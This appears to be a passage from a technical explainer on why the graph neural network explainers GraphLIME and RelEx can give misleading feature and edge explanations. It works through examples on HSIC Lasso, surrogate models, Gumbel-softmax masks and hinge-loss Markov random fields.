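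HSIC Lasso is working as intended here. Feature selection methods like it are usually meant to give good predictions from few features. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that a set of features chosen for that purpose may exclude many that are relevant but redundant. Replacing "policy" and "agent" with one word that summarises both is an improvement if the aim is to predict the output, but a mistake if the aim is to find out what the model uses. Kakkad and colleagues warn that post-hoc explainers in general may pick out features that are only spuriously correlated with the task.

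Stability doesn't prevent this mistake either. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) derives an upper bound on how much GraphLIME's coefficients can change when someone adds noise to the node features. But in the six-paper case the wrong answer, "reward", is the unique optimum, so even a perfectly stable explainer would return it every time.

Knowing which of these six papers contain the reported word, "reward", is enough to tell what the model outputs for each. If another paper from the same area of the literature contains "reward", that is some evidence about its label too. But this doesn't show what the model would output if an author removed the word.

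### A word that every paper contains

GraphLIME can only find a word that some papers in the neighbourhood contain and others lack. If every paper contains the word, all pairs of papers are equally similar in that feature, so the Gram matrix consists entirely of ones and centring turns every entry into zero. The normalising step then divides zero by zero. Yamada and colleagues' version of HSIC Lasso first scales each feature to a standard deviation of 1, which is also impossible for a constant feature. Software can work around the division, but the word still contributes nothing to the fit.

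Suppose a model gives a paper a 90% probability of being about Neural Networks if it contains "neuron" and 0% otherwise, then adds one percentage point if it contains "figure". Six neighbouring papers all contain "neuron", and three of them also contain "figure". The model gives those three a probability of 91% and the other three 90%. When GraphLIME explains this probability, it gives "figure" a coefficient of 0.9 and leaves out "neuron". Yet deleting "neuron" from one of these papers would lower its probability by 90 points, while deleting "figure" would lower it by one.

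The coefficient of "figure" is so large because GraphLIME normalises the Gram matrices. If the outputs had been 1 and 0, the entries of their centred Gram matrix would have been about 0.20 and −0.20. With outputs of 0.91 and 0.90, they are about 0.000025 and −0.000025, nearly eight thousand times smaller. Dividing by the Frobenius norm turns both into the same matrix, with entries of 1/6 and −1/6, which removes the information about how much the predictions differ. Without this step for the outputs, the relevance of "figure" would be 0.00015, far below the penalty, and the list would be empty. It would also be empty if the six predictions were exactly equal, since there would be nothing to fit.

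Homophily makes these situations likely. On Cora, an average of 83% of a paper's neighbours share its label, and the average paper has four neighbours. If each neighbour matched independently with that probability, all four would match in about 47% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because mismatches cluster in papers on the border between topics. Complete agreement is rarer in a two-step neighbourhood, which contains more papers.

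Message passing adds to the problem by making the outputs of linked nodes more alike. In the toy network of papers A to D, the numbers for "reward" start at 0 and 1. The gap between them shrinks to 1/3 after one round, 1/9 after two and less than 0.00002 after ten, while the relevance of "reward" stays at 1.

"Figure" explains why the model is slightly more confident about some of these papers than about others, not why it chose the topic. Explaining the differences between neighbours comes closer to explaining the choice of topic when the target lies on the border between topics, because the neighbours then differ largely in their labels. A user can check for this by looking at the spread of the predictions before reading the list of words. If all of them are between 0.90 and 0.91, the list explains very little about why the model chose the topic.

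### Words that matter only in combination

HSIC Lasso computes a separate Gram matrix for each feature and adds them up. It therefore assumes that every important feature leaves a trace in the output by itself. The standard counterexample is a model that outputs 1 if a paper contains exactly one of two words:

$$f_1 = (0, 0, 1, 1), \qquad f_2 = (0, 1, 0, 1), \qquad y = (0, 1, 1, 0)$$

Together the two features determine the output completely. Separately, each is useless. Among the papers with $f_1 = 1$, one has an output of 1 and the other has an output of 0, and the same holds for the papers with $f_1 = 0$. In terms of the centred vectors,

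$$\tilde{f}_1^\top \tilde{y} = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$$

and likewise for $f_2$. Both relevances are zero, so both coefficients are zero, and they would be zero even without a penalty.

HSIC can detect this relationship if the kernel covers both words at once. Two papers then have a similarity of 1 if they agree on both words, 0.61 if they agree on one and 0.37 if they agree on neither. The normalised HSIC between the pair of words and the output is about 0.17. But HSIC Lasso never computes this joint table of similarities, and no weighted sum of the two words' separate tables can detect the relationship.

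Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) ran a test of this kind in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, using two relevant features and twenty that were pure noise. Correlation, mutual information and a forward search using HSIC all failed because they judged each feature independently. A backward search using HSIC found both relevant features, even in small samples. It starts with all the features in one kernel and repeatedly discards those whose removal leaves the highest HSIC.

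HSIC Lasso can still handle many combinations. In one of their experiments, Yamada and colleagues generated data from

$$Y = X_1 e^{2X_2} + X_3^2 + \text{noise}$$

with 997 irrelevant features alongside. HSIC Lasso selected good features here, while a method that assumes the effects simply add up performed poorly. Although $X_1$ and $X_2$ act jointly, each also leaves its own trace: the sign of $X_1$ sets the sign of the first term, and a larger $X_2$ spreads the values of $Y$ further apart.

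Perfect cancellation also requires papers with both words to be as common as papers with neither, which is unlikely in Cora, where most words are missing from most papers. Without the paper that contains both words, the relevance of each rises from zero to 1/4, and GraphLIME gives each a coefficient of 0.12. The list then correctly includes both words, but it can't show that a paper containing both would get an output of 0.

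Guyon and Elisseeff suggest adding products of features when one suspects that the features depend on each other. For Cora, that would add 1,026,028 features, one for each pair of words, and GraphLIME would have to select from them using the same few papers.

Another known weakness of HSIC does not carry over to GraphLIME. Liu and Ruan (2024), in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, prove that choosing the set of features with the highest joint HSIC can leave out a feature needed to explain the output fully. In an example that follows their construction, one word agrees with the output in 90% of papers and a second in 65%, and the two words are independent given the output. The second word improves one's estimate of the output, but the first word alone has a higher HSIC than the two together, so maximizing HSIC drops the second. Liu and Ruan state that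 their counterexamples don't extend to HSIC Lasso, the regression GraphLIME uses. In this example, with a penalty of 0.02 and plenty of papers, HSIC Lasso keeps both words, with coefficients of about 0.62 and 0.03.

### Twenty papers and 1,433 words

GraphLIME also needs enough papers to tell a real association from a lucky one. Consider a neighbourhood of 20 papers, half with an output of 1 and half with an output of 0. Sixty words that the model ignores occur in five papers each, at random. The probability that all five papers containing a given word have the same output is

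$$\frac{2\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{504}{15504} \approx 3.3\%$$

Sixty words should produce about two such coincidences on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. Each coincidence gives its word a relevance of 1/3.

A word that the model does use can easily score less than that. If it also occurs in five papers and pushes their outputs towards 1, but the words of neighbouring papers outweigh it in one of them, its relevance is 0.12.

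HSIC Lasso compares the papers in pairs, which gives it 400 numbers to fit, but those numbers all come from the same 20 papers. Yamada and colleagues assume that the samples are independent, and papers that cite each other are not, so there may effectively be fewer than 20 observations. In an extreme case, ten of the papers come from one laboratory and ten from another, each laboratory has its own jargon, and the model classifies the two groups differently. There are then effectively only two observations, and every word that one laboratory uses in all its papers and the other never uses has a relevance of 1.

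HSIC Lasso was built for data with few samples and many features. On one image dataset with 100 samples and 10,000 features, Yamada and colleagues trained a classifier on the 50 features it selected and reached 96.4% accuracy, matching or beating every other method they tried. This shows only that the selected features were sufficient for prediction. Many other sets of 50 might have done as well, and the test doesn't show which features an existing model relies on. *N$^3$LARS* (2014) also says that HSIC Lasso outperforms earlier methods when samples are few, but notes that its statistical properties "are not well studied".

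Yamada and colleagues mention one remedy, stability selection, which runs HSIC Lasso many times on random subsets of the data and counts how often it picks each feature. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) develops another, significance tests for the selected features. Ordinary tests would be too lenient, because the method has already picked those features for their high scores. However, the guarantees for the new tests are asymptotic, meaning that they hold as the number of samples grows large, and a neighbourhood of 20 papers is a very small sample. The GraphLIME algorithm includes neither remedy and reports the top K features without any measure of uncertainty.

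Some high scores are unlikely to be coincidences. If a word occurs in ten of 20 independent papers, the probability that it matches the output perfectly by chance, in either direction, is about 1 in 92,000. Even with 1,433 such words, the probability that at least one matches perfectly by chance is less than 2%. GraphLIME is therefore most reliable with common words, strong associations and large neighbourhoods of papers that aren't near-copies of each other.

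### When the deciding words are in other papers

Huang and colleagues write the model's output for node $i$ as $f(x_i)$, a function of that node's own features. In *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) write it as $F(X, A)$, where $X$ contains the features of all the nodes and $A$ the links between them. Only the second form is accurate for a GNN, and the difference can change GraphLIME's answer completely.

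Take a model with one round of message passing that outputs 1 for a paper if at least one of its neighbours contains "neuron". It ignores the paper's own words, and it ignores "table" everywhere. The target is paper P, and with N = 1 GraphLIME's dataset consists of P and its three neighbours:

| Paper | Linked to | "neuron" | "table" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R, S | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | P, T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
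| R | P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper T, which contains "neuron", is two links from P and so isn't in the dataset. The model outputs 1 for P because of Q and R, and 1 for Q because of T.

The relevance of "neuron" is 0, since one of the two papers containing it has an output of 1 and the other an output of 0. The relevance of "table" is 1. GraphLIME's explanation for P is "table", with a coefficient of 0.9. But deleting "table" from every paper would change nothing, while deleting "neuron" from Q and R would change P's output to 0.

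GraphLIME has paired each output with the wrong paper's words, and one output depends on a paper outside its dataset. The second problem arises even when N equals the number of rounds, because the dataset then covers the whole computation graph of the target but not those of its neighbours. With two rounds and N = 2, the outputs in the dataset can depend on papers four links from the target.

This model is an exaggeration, since most GNNs also use a node's own features. Homophily also makes this assumption more plausible, although it deprives GraphLIME of variation between predictions. If linked papers tend to use the same words, a paper's own words are a reasonable substitute for its neighbours' words, and GraphLIME can identify the right word without identifying which paper's use of it mattered. A user can't count on this in a network such as Chameleon, where only 23% of the edges join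 nodes with the same label.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to question GraphLIME's use of a nonlinear surrogate for node features. Huang and colleagues chose one because GNNs may be highly nonlinear even close to the node being explained. But Wang and colleagues prove that a graph convolutional network with ReLU is locally linear in the node features as long as the links stay fixed. They add that the linear regions are usually tiny, and real neighbours differ from each other by much more than that, so a nonlinear method can still be useful for features. With more than one layer, however, the network is not locally linear in the links, so a linear approximation fails for them even at close range, and GraphLIME has no variable for a link.

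### The objection that GraphLIME ignores structure

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* objects that GraphLIME explains node features but not nodes and edges, which the survey considers more important for graph data. If a model classified papers by citation count, GraphLIME could only report words that happen to be more common in highly cited papers. The survey adds that GraphLIME can't be applied directly to graph classification, where a model gives one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. GraphLIME would then have no neighbouring outputs to compare.

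GraphLIME can reasonably leave edges out of its explanations, since a user who wants to know which words mattered has little use for a list of edges. Other explainers can cover structure, and Huang and colleagues criticise GNNExplainer for concentrating on it at the expense of features. But this division of work doesn't justify leaving edges out of the calculation. For paper P, GraphLIME gave the wrong word because it didn't keep track of which papers were linked to which.

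The optional weighting by the adjacency matrix doesn't fix this. It multiplies every Gram matrix, entry by entry, by a matrix that has a 1 for each linked pair of papers and for each paper with itself, and a 0 everywhere else. For P, the Gram matrices of "table" and of the output are identical before this step, so they are identical after it, and "table" is still the whole explanation, with a relevance of 1. The weighting changes which pairs of papers GraphLIME compares, but GraphLIME still matches each paper's output with that paper's own words.

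Huang and colleagues anticipated this objection and named two directions for future work: explaining a whole set of nodes that the model puts in the same class, and finding the subgraph that most influences a prediction.

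## How does RelEx choose the edges it reports?

Huang and colleagues left the search for an influential subgraph to future work, and RelEx is a method for that search. Ideally it would find the smallest set of links that is enough for the model to predict the same class as before. Let $A_i$ be the adjacency matrix of node $i$'s computation graph, $f$ the model and $Y_i$ the class it predicts for the node. The mask $M$ has a 1 for every edge to keep and a 0 for every edge to drop. The ideal mask minimises

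$$L\left(Y_i,\ f(A_i \odot M)\right) + \Psi(M)$$

The loss $L$ is small if the model still predicts $Y_i$ on the reduced graph, and the penalty $\Psi$ grows with the size of the mask.

The only certain way to find this minimum for a black-box model is to run the model on every subset of edges. Twenty edges have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets. At a hundred runs a second, running the model on all of them would take about three hours, and doing the same for forty edges would take about 350 years.

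The toy network of papers A to D is small enough to solve by hand. The one-round model classifies A as Reinforcement Learning because of its neighbours B and C. With only one of those links, A's scores for the two classes tie at 1/2, so the ideal mask keeps both links. Under the two-round model, the ideal mask is empty, because with no links A has only its own word, "neuron", and the model predicts Neural Networks with full confidence. Yet deleting D from the full graph flips that prediction. The objective finds links that are sufficient for a prediction, and these can differ from the links whose removal would change it.

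RelEx first samples subgraphs and queries the model on them. It then looks for the best mask with its surrogate $g$ instead of the model, so that it can use gradient descent.

### Sampling connected subgraphs

RelEx grows each sample outwards from the target node by breadth-first search, which visits the nodes one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. It keeps only a random selection of the neighbours it meets and continues only from those, so every sample is a connected piece of the graph that includes the target.

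On a tree, this makes distant edges less likely to appear in a sample. If each edge is kept with probability 0.8, an edge one step out appears with probability 0.8. An edge two steps out appears only if the edge before it is also kept, so its probability is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. For an edge three steps out, the probability is $0.8^3 = 0.512$.

If a target has two neighbours, each of which leads to two more nodes, and each of those to another two, the tree has 14 edges. Only 676 of its 16,384 subsets of edges form a connected piece containing the target. Samples contain about 8.3 of the 14 edges on average, and about 4% contain the whole tree.

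Leaving out the disconnected subsets loses no information when the model is a GNN. Nodes in a detached piece of the graph can't send messages to the target, so they don't affect the model's output for it.

The samples contain less evidence about outer edges than about inner ones. Out of 1,000 samples, about 488 lack a given edge three steps out. In 360 of those, the path from the target to that edge is already broken, so the edge couldn't have affected the target. Only the other 128 show what the model does when the edge is missing but the path up to it is intact. For an edge next to the target, the number is 200.

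Cycles make distant nodes more likely to be included in a sample. In the toy network, D can reach A through B or through C. If each of the four edges were kept independently with probability 0.8, at least one of the two routes would be intact in about 87% of samples, compared with 64% if there were only one route.

### A surrogate that is itself a GNN

RelEx now has a list of subgraphs $A^{(z)}$ and the model's answer for each. It trains the surrogate to give the same answers:

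$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} L\left(f(A^{(z)}),\ g(A^{(z)})\right)$$

The surrogate is a graph convolutional network, a type of GNN that Kipf and Welling introduced. Its residual connections pass the output of earlier layers to later ones. Unlike LIME's linear model, the surrogate can represent edges that matter only in combination.

RelEx takes the residual design from *Understanding the Representation Power of Graph Neural Networks in Learning Graph Topology* (2019), which studies how well such networks can compute graph moments. The moment of order $p$ for a node is the number of walks of $p$ steps that start there:

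$$M_p(A)_i = \sum_j (A^p)_{ij}$$

A node's first moment is its number of neighbours. Two linear layers that each sum values over a node's neighbours produce the second moment but lose the first. A residual connection carries the first moment forward, so the network can combine the two in any proportion. The paper proves that a network with residual connections and at least $p$ layers can learn the moment of order $p$, using a number of neurons that depends on $p$ but not on the size of the graph.

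These counts are useful to RelEx because its samples differ only in their links. The theorem shows what the network can represent, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a limited number of subgraphs will find the right weights.

Kakkad and colleagues note that people can't interpret RelEx's surrogate, a GNN, unlike the surrogates in the other surrogate methods they cover. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* objects that the surrogate and the mask are both approximations, and that each makes the result less trustworthy. It also argues that the surrogate is unnecessary because mask methods can explain the original model directly.

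This is a fair objection if the user has gradients. GNNExplainer can then find a mask on the real model, and an imitation can only add errors. Without gradients, the direct alternative is to search by trial and error. The same survey describes Causal Screening, which builds an explanation by repeatedly adding the edge with the largest effect on the model's prediction. Choosing ten edges out of a hundred this way takes about 955 trials, so it doesn't obviously take more computation than querying the model on a thousand samples. But once the surrogate exists, RelEx can adjust all the edges together and try any number of masks without running the model again.

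### Soft and hard masks

The surrogate is differentiable whether or not the original model is. RelEx therefore replaces $f$ with $g$ in the ideal objective and minimises

$$L\left(Y_i,\ g(A_i \odot M)\right) + \Psi(M)$$

by gradient descent. Gradient descent needs a mask that can change gradually, and RelEx has two versions of it.

The sigmoid version learns a soft mask, as GNNExplainer does. It gives each edge the value $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ can be any number. These values rank the edges but don't determine how many belong in the explanation. If three edges have the values 0.55, 0.52 and 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 keeps two of them and a threshold of 0.53 keeps one. The learned values are often this close together, which makes it hard to choose a threshold.

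*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* describes another weakness of soft masks, the "introduced evidence" problem, in which any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the graph. A citation can't partly exist, and RelEx trained its surrogate only on graphs with whole edges, so a graph with a citation edge weighted 0.52 is unlike any input in the training data.

The other version uses the Gumbel-softmax, a way of making random yes-or-no choices that gradient descent can still adjust. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced it for choices among any number of categories. For an edge there are two, keep and drop. If $\pi$ is the probability of keeping the edge, its mask value is

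$$m = \frac{e^{(\log \pi + g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log \pi + g_1)/\tau} + e^{(\log(1-\pi) + g_0)/\tau}}$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_0$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, each computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, "keep" has the larger exponent with probability exactly $\pi$. All the randomness is in $g_1$ and $g_0$, so $m$ varies smoothly with $\pi$, and gradient descent can raise or lower $\pi$.

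The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $m$ comes to 0 or 1. For an edge with $\pi = 0.7$ and the draws $g_1 = 0.2$ and $g_0 = 0.5$, the mask value is 0.63 at a temperature of 1 and 0.996 at a temperature of 0.1.

Lowering the temperature brings the values closer to 0 or 1 but makes the gradients more variable, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, though never to zero. The values are therefore never exactly 0 or 1, and the "hard" mask is only approximately hard. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, such masks are a third type, between soft and discrete, and largely alleviate the problem of introduced evidence. Jang and colleagues also offer a variant that rounds the value when computing the output and uses the unrounded value only for the gradient.

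### Few edges and few nodes

The penalty $\Psi$, which keeps the explanation short, has two parts. The L1 norm adds up all the mask values, and pushes unhelpful edges towards zero as the Lasso does with features. The L2,1 norm treats each row of the mask, which contains the edges of one node, as a group:

$$\lVert M \rVert_{2,1} = \sum_{i} \sqrt{\sum_{j} M_{ij}^2}$$

The square root makes edges cheaper at nodes that already have some. A node's first edge adds 1 to its row's contribution, while a fourth edge adds only $\sqrt{4} - \sqrt{3} \approx 0.27$. A node with no edges in the explanation contributes nothing. The effect is easiest to see by comparing different arrangements of four whole edges, each of which appears in two rows, once for each end:

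| Arrangement of four edges | L1 | L2,1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of four nodes | 8 | 5.66 |
| Star with a central node | 8 | 6.00 |
| Path through five nodes | 8 | 6.24 |
| Four edges with no node in common | 8 | 8.00 |

L1 penalises these arrangements equally, but L2,1 gives compact ones a smaller penalty. That suits someone looking for rings in a molecule. However, this preference comes from the explainer rather than the model, since a ring receives a smaller penalty than a path even if both preserve the model's prediction equally well. How much this matters depends on the weight the user gives the penalty.

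### Several explanations for one prediction

A prediction can have more than one sufficient explanation. If a paper has two separate groups of neighbours, and either group would be enough for the model to predict Reinforcement Learning, a single small mask will show only one group.

RelEx can learn a series of masks, each of which earns a reward for differing from the ones before. For mask number $t$, it minimises

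$$L\left(Y_i,\ g(A_i \odot M^{(t)})\right) + \Psi(M^{(t)}) - \alpha_H \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} H\left(M^{(t)}, M^{(s)}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_H$ sets the size of the reward, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between two masks, which for edges $e$ is

$$H(M, M') = -\sum_e \left[ M_e \log M'_e + (1 - M_e)\log(1 - M'_e) \right]$$

Suppose the target has two edges, and the first mask gives them the values 0.9 and 0.1. A second mask with the same values has a cross-entropy of 0.65 with the first. If the second mask's values are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the cross-entropy rises to 4.17. With $\alpha_H = 0.1$, this change lowers the objective by 0.35.

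This reward can also make RelEx choose a worse explanation. Suppose the surrogate gives the predicted class a probability of 95% under the first mask and 70% under the swapped one. The loss, $-\log P$, then rises by 0.31, which is less than the reward of 0.35, so RelEx would choose the swapped mask even though it preserves the prediction less well. Users should therefore check each mask's loss before treating the masks as equally good reasons.

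Zhang and colleagues present the masks as several "right" explanations, some of which make more sense than others to someone who knows the domain. The masks can overlap. For an atom in both a pentagon and a hexagon of a molecule, the first mask covered the pentagon and the second covered both rings. Choosing between them by domain knowledge is reasonable if the aim is to learn chemistry, but it favors the more plausible explanation even though both masks may be sufficient for the model's prediction.

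### A model made of logical rules

RelEx uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model doesn't have to be a neural network. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to hinge-loss Markov random fields (HL-MRFs). *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) describes these models and a language for writing them as logical rules. Bach and colleagues used them to classify papers in Cora, among other tasks.

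Zhang and colleagues' simplest rule was

$$\mathrm{HasCat}(A, cat) \wedge \mathrm{Link}(A, B) \rightarrow \mathrm{HasCat}(B, cat)$$

One rule is that if A belongs to a category and has a link to B, then B belongs to that category too. Two more rules extend this to chains of two and three links.

Each statement has a truth value between 0 and 1, and the model pays a penalty when a rule fails. Write $a$ and $b$ for the degrees to which A and B belong to the category, and $\ell$ for the link. The penalty for the rule above is

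$$\max\{a + \ell - b - 1,\ 0\}$$

If A certainly belongs ($a = 1$), the link exists ($\ell = 1$) and B has the value 0.3, the penalty is 0.7. It falls to zero as $b$ rises to 1. If the link doesn't exist ($\ell = 0$), the penalty is zero for every value of $b$, so the rule has no effect on B. The function is called a "hinge-loss" because it is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. A user may also square the penalty.

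An HL-MRF adds up the penalties $\phi_j$ of all the rules, each with a weight $w_j$, and makes joint assignments with a lower total more probable:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(y, x)\right)$$

Here $x$ stands for what is known, such as the links and the categories of some nodes, and $y$ for the categories to predict. The prediction is the most probable $y$, which has the smallest total penalty. Finding it is a convex optimization problem.

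The prediction is thus the solution to a minimisation problem, and it need not have a gradient. Suppose paper U has links $\ell_V$ and $\ell_W$ to two papers that certainly belong to the category. The rule has weight 2, and another rule, with weight 3, says that papers don't belong to the category unless there is evidence that they do. The model then chooses the value $y$ for U that minimises

$$2\max\{\ell_V - y,\ 0\} + 2\max\{\ell_W - y,\ 0\} + 3y$$

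With both links in place, the total is $4 - y$, so the model sets $y = 1$. With only one link, the total is $2 + y$, so the model sets $y = 0$. For links of any strength, the solution is $y = \min(\ell_V, \ell_W)$. Weakening either link from 1 to 0.99 lowers $y$ by 0.01, and weakening both to 0.99 also lowers it by 0.01. No gradient can describe this, because a gradient would add the two effects and give a drop of 0.02.

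RelEx needs only the model's output values. U has four possible graphs, and the model outputs 1 for the graph with both links and 0 for the other three. A surrogate that reproduces those four outputs gives a usable gradient, and the mask search should keep both links. Querying the model is also easy, because in Bach and colleagues' language a user can declare that the data lists every link, and any link missing from the list then counts as 0. The user can perturb the graph by deleting lines from the list and solving the problem again.

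HL-MRFs make it harder to choose which part of the graph to sample. A GNN's computation graph extends only a fixed number of steps from the node, but an HL-MRF has no such limit, even when its rules span at most three links, because it predicts all the unknown categories together. A labelled paper can raise the value of its neighbour, which can raise the value of the next paper, and so on along a chain of any length. If RelEx samples only the nodes within three steps, it may leave out a paper that the prediction depends on.

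Researchers have since found ways to get gradients from such models. *Convex and Bilevel Optimization for Neuro-Symbolic Inference and Learning* (2024) gives a smooth, regularised version of the minimisation problem for an extension of the rule language that includes neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) uses a similar formulation to guarantee differentiability and train the neural and logical parts together. HL-MRFs are therefore a weaker example of a model without gradients than they were in 2020. But those gradients are used to train the model's parameters, while an explainer needs gradients with respect to the links. Neither kind is available to someone who can only send data to an existing system and see its predictions.

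### The 2021 version

RelEx appeared as a preprint in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues published it in 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The steps of the method are the same in both versions. The published version adds a measure of spread to the scores for HL-MRFs and a citation of GraphLIME. In the preprint, they had described GNNExplainer as the only existing work on explaining GNNs, although GraphLIME had come out earlier that year.

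The conclusion of the published version also calls RelEx a simple and practically more feasible alternative to existing explainers, with "minimal requirements". Its requirements are minimal in access to the model but not in computation. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes RelEx as time-consuming because it builds a new dataset and surrogate for each explanation. Explaining every paper in Cora would mean training 2,708 surrogate networks, while the model they imitate had to be trained only once.

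## When do RelEx's assumptions break?

RelEx stops querying the model once it has answers for its samples. From then on it works only with the surrogate, and nothing in the procedure compares the finished explanation with the model. Write $p_f$ and $p_g$ for the probabilities that the model and the surrogate give to the predicted class, $\tilde{M}$ for the soft mask at the end of the search, and $M$ for the whole edges that the user finally reads. How far the model falls short of full confidence on the explanation is then

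$$1 - p_f(M) = \underbrace{1 - p_g(\tilde{M})}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{p_g(\tilde{M}) - p_g(M)}_{\text{rounding}} + \underbrace{p_g(M) - p_f(M)}_{\text{surrogate error}}$$

RelEx's search optimises only the search term and the penalty on size. GNNExplainer also has a rounding term, but it has no surrogate error because it optimises its mask on the model itself.

### The surrogate is weakest on small graphs

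Zhang and colleagues require the surrogate to be "locally faithful", meaning that it should match the model near the target's full computation graph. But the penalty pushes the search towards small graphs, which are rare among the samples. In the earlier 14-edge tree, with each edge kept with probability 0.8, only about 5 samples in 1,000 have exactly two edges. Any particular two-edge graph appears about once in 1,000 samples, and there is a 36% chance that it doesn't appear at all.

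Suppose a two-class model gives the predicted class a probability of 90% on a graph with links a, b and c, but only 40% with a and b alone. The surrogate is right about the three-edge graph but gives 60% for the two-edge one. With $-\log p$ as the loss and a penalty of 0.5 per edge, the two masks compare as follows:

| Mask | Score on the surrogate | Score on the model |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.51 + 1.00 = 1.51 | 0.92 + 1.00 = 1.92 |
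| a, b, c | 0.11 + 1.50 = 1.61 | 0.11 + 1.50 = 1.61 |

RelEx prefers a and b. On the graph that it presents as the reason for the prediction, the model predicts the other class.

Such an error would barely affect the surrogate's training loss. If the two-edge graph appears once in 1,000 samples, an error of 20 percentage points on it raises the average error by 0.02 points. The search also favours masks on which the surrogate is too confident, because it looks for small masks on which the surrogate is confident.

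Submitting the graph with only a and b would reveal the problem, because the model returns 40%. The user could then add that graph to the training data, retrain the surrogate and search again. This extra query adds almost nothing to the thousand already made for the samples. It measures the combined effect of all three terms, but it can't show whether a smaller set of edges would have been enough.

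*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports a related failure in other explainers, where adding the next-best edges to an explanation sometimes made it worse at preserving the model's prediction. The paper points out that the explainer relies on a proxy for the effect of a set of edges, and this proxy can be inaccurate when one more edge is added.

RelEx's surrogate may not learn to copy the model closely. Most of the evidence on knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, comes from outside graphs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that a copy can make very different predictions from the original even when it has the capacity to match it perfectly, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100%. RelEx's surrogate has an easier job, since it only has to imitate the output for one node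 on pieces of one neighbourhood, but it may still fail to learn everything it could represent. For a different explainer, *Distill n' Explain* (2023) proves a bound on unfaithfulness that depends directly on how closely the surrogate copies the model.

The surrogate cannot approximate some models, however long it trains. Zhang and colleagues write it as a function of the edges alone, but a graph convolutional network also needs starting numbers for each node. If every node starts with the same numbers, the network can't distinguish a missing link to one neighbour from a missing link to another. Suppose a paper has one neighbour about rewards and one about neurons, and the model gives Reinforcement Learning 90% with only the link to the rewards paper and 10% with only the link to the neurons paper. The surrogate has to give both graphs the same prediction, and if the graphs are equally common,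 the best one is 50%.

Giving the surrogate the papers' word features solves that problem. But if a graph's nodes have no distinguishing features, the surrogate can still fail to imitate a rule-based model. A logical rule can refer to three nodes that all link to one another. A graph convolutional network whose nodes all start with the same numbers can't distinguish a node in such a triangle from a node in a ring of six, because every node in both has two neighbours.

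### Fractional edges

The surrogate's training on whole edges doesn't determine its output for the fractional ones in a sigmoid mask.

Recall paper U in the rule-based model, whose output is 1 if both its links are present and 0 otherwise. Write $m_V$ and $m_W$ for the mask values of the links. These two surrogates both match the model on all four possible graphs:

$$g_1 = m_V\, m_W, \qquad g_2 = \max\{m_V + m_W - 1,\ 0\}$$

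Suppose both mask values start at 0.45, the loss is squared error, and there is a penalty of 0.1 per edge. On $g_1$, gradient descent raises both values to about 0.97, so the explanation correctly contains both links. On $g_2$, the output is zero and stays at zero if the mask changes slightly, so the loss has no gradient and only the penalty changes the mask, shrinking both values to zero. The explanation is empty, although U's output without its links is 0.

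So two surrogates with no error on any real graph can lead to opposite explanations. If the mask had started at 0.7, $g_2$ would also have kept both links.

Experiments on other GNNs suggest that fractional edges are also a practical concern. A soft mask changes how much each neighbour contributes to message passing, even if it removes no edges. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that produce edge scores as part of each prediction. When they fed a network the graph it had masked, the scores of some edges changed, mainly unimportant ones. Those networks had at least trained on fractional edges, which RelEx's surrogate never does.

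Even a weight of zero may not be equivalent to deleting an edge. *GInX-Eval* (2023) compares the two on MUTAG, a set of molecules, by removing 90% of the edges in an order based on the known correct explanations and then fine-tuning the model. Accuracy fell by 28% when the edges were deleted, but by only 10% when they stayed in the graph with a weight of zero. The model could apparently still learn from them. This can happen when a model averages over neighbours. If a node has four neighbours and one edge has weight zero, an implementation that still divides by four gives a different result from one that divides by three.

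The rounding term appears when the user turns the soft mask into a list of edges. Qu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *RISE* that mask methods ignore the resulting change in the output while they optimise. GNNExplainer and its successors penalise mask values far from 0 and 1, which helps but needs careful tuning. The penalties Zhang and colleagues describe for RelEx favour few edges and few nodes, but do not specifically discourage values between 0 and 1. Qu and colleagues also warn that small mismatches add up over many edges, so a densely connected neighbourhood is at greater risk.

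An alternative is to round the mask during the search, so that the surrogate receives only whole edges. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) does this for another explainer and, like the rounding variant of the Gumbel-softmax, ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. This biases the gradient, as the paper acknowledges. Rounding wouldn't help paper U either, because both links start at 0.45 and round to zero, where even $g_1$ has no gradient.

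RelEx's Gumbel-softmax version is more likely to work on $g_1$. If each of the two links has a keep-probability of 0.45, about half of the random draws keep exactly one, and the gradient then favours adding the other. Its nearly hard masks also make it the safer choice when the model takes graphs of whole edges as input, although it doesn't reduce the surrogate's error.

### What the model has to allow

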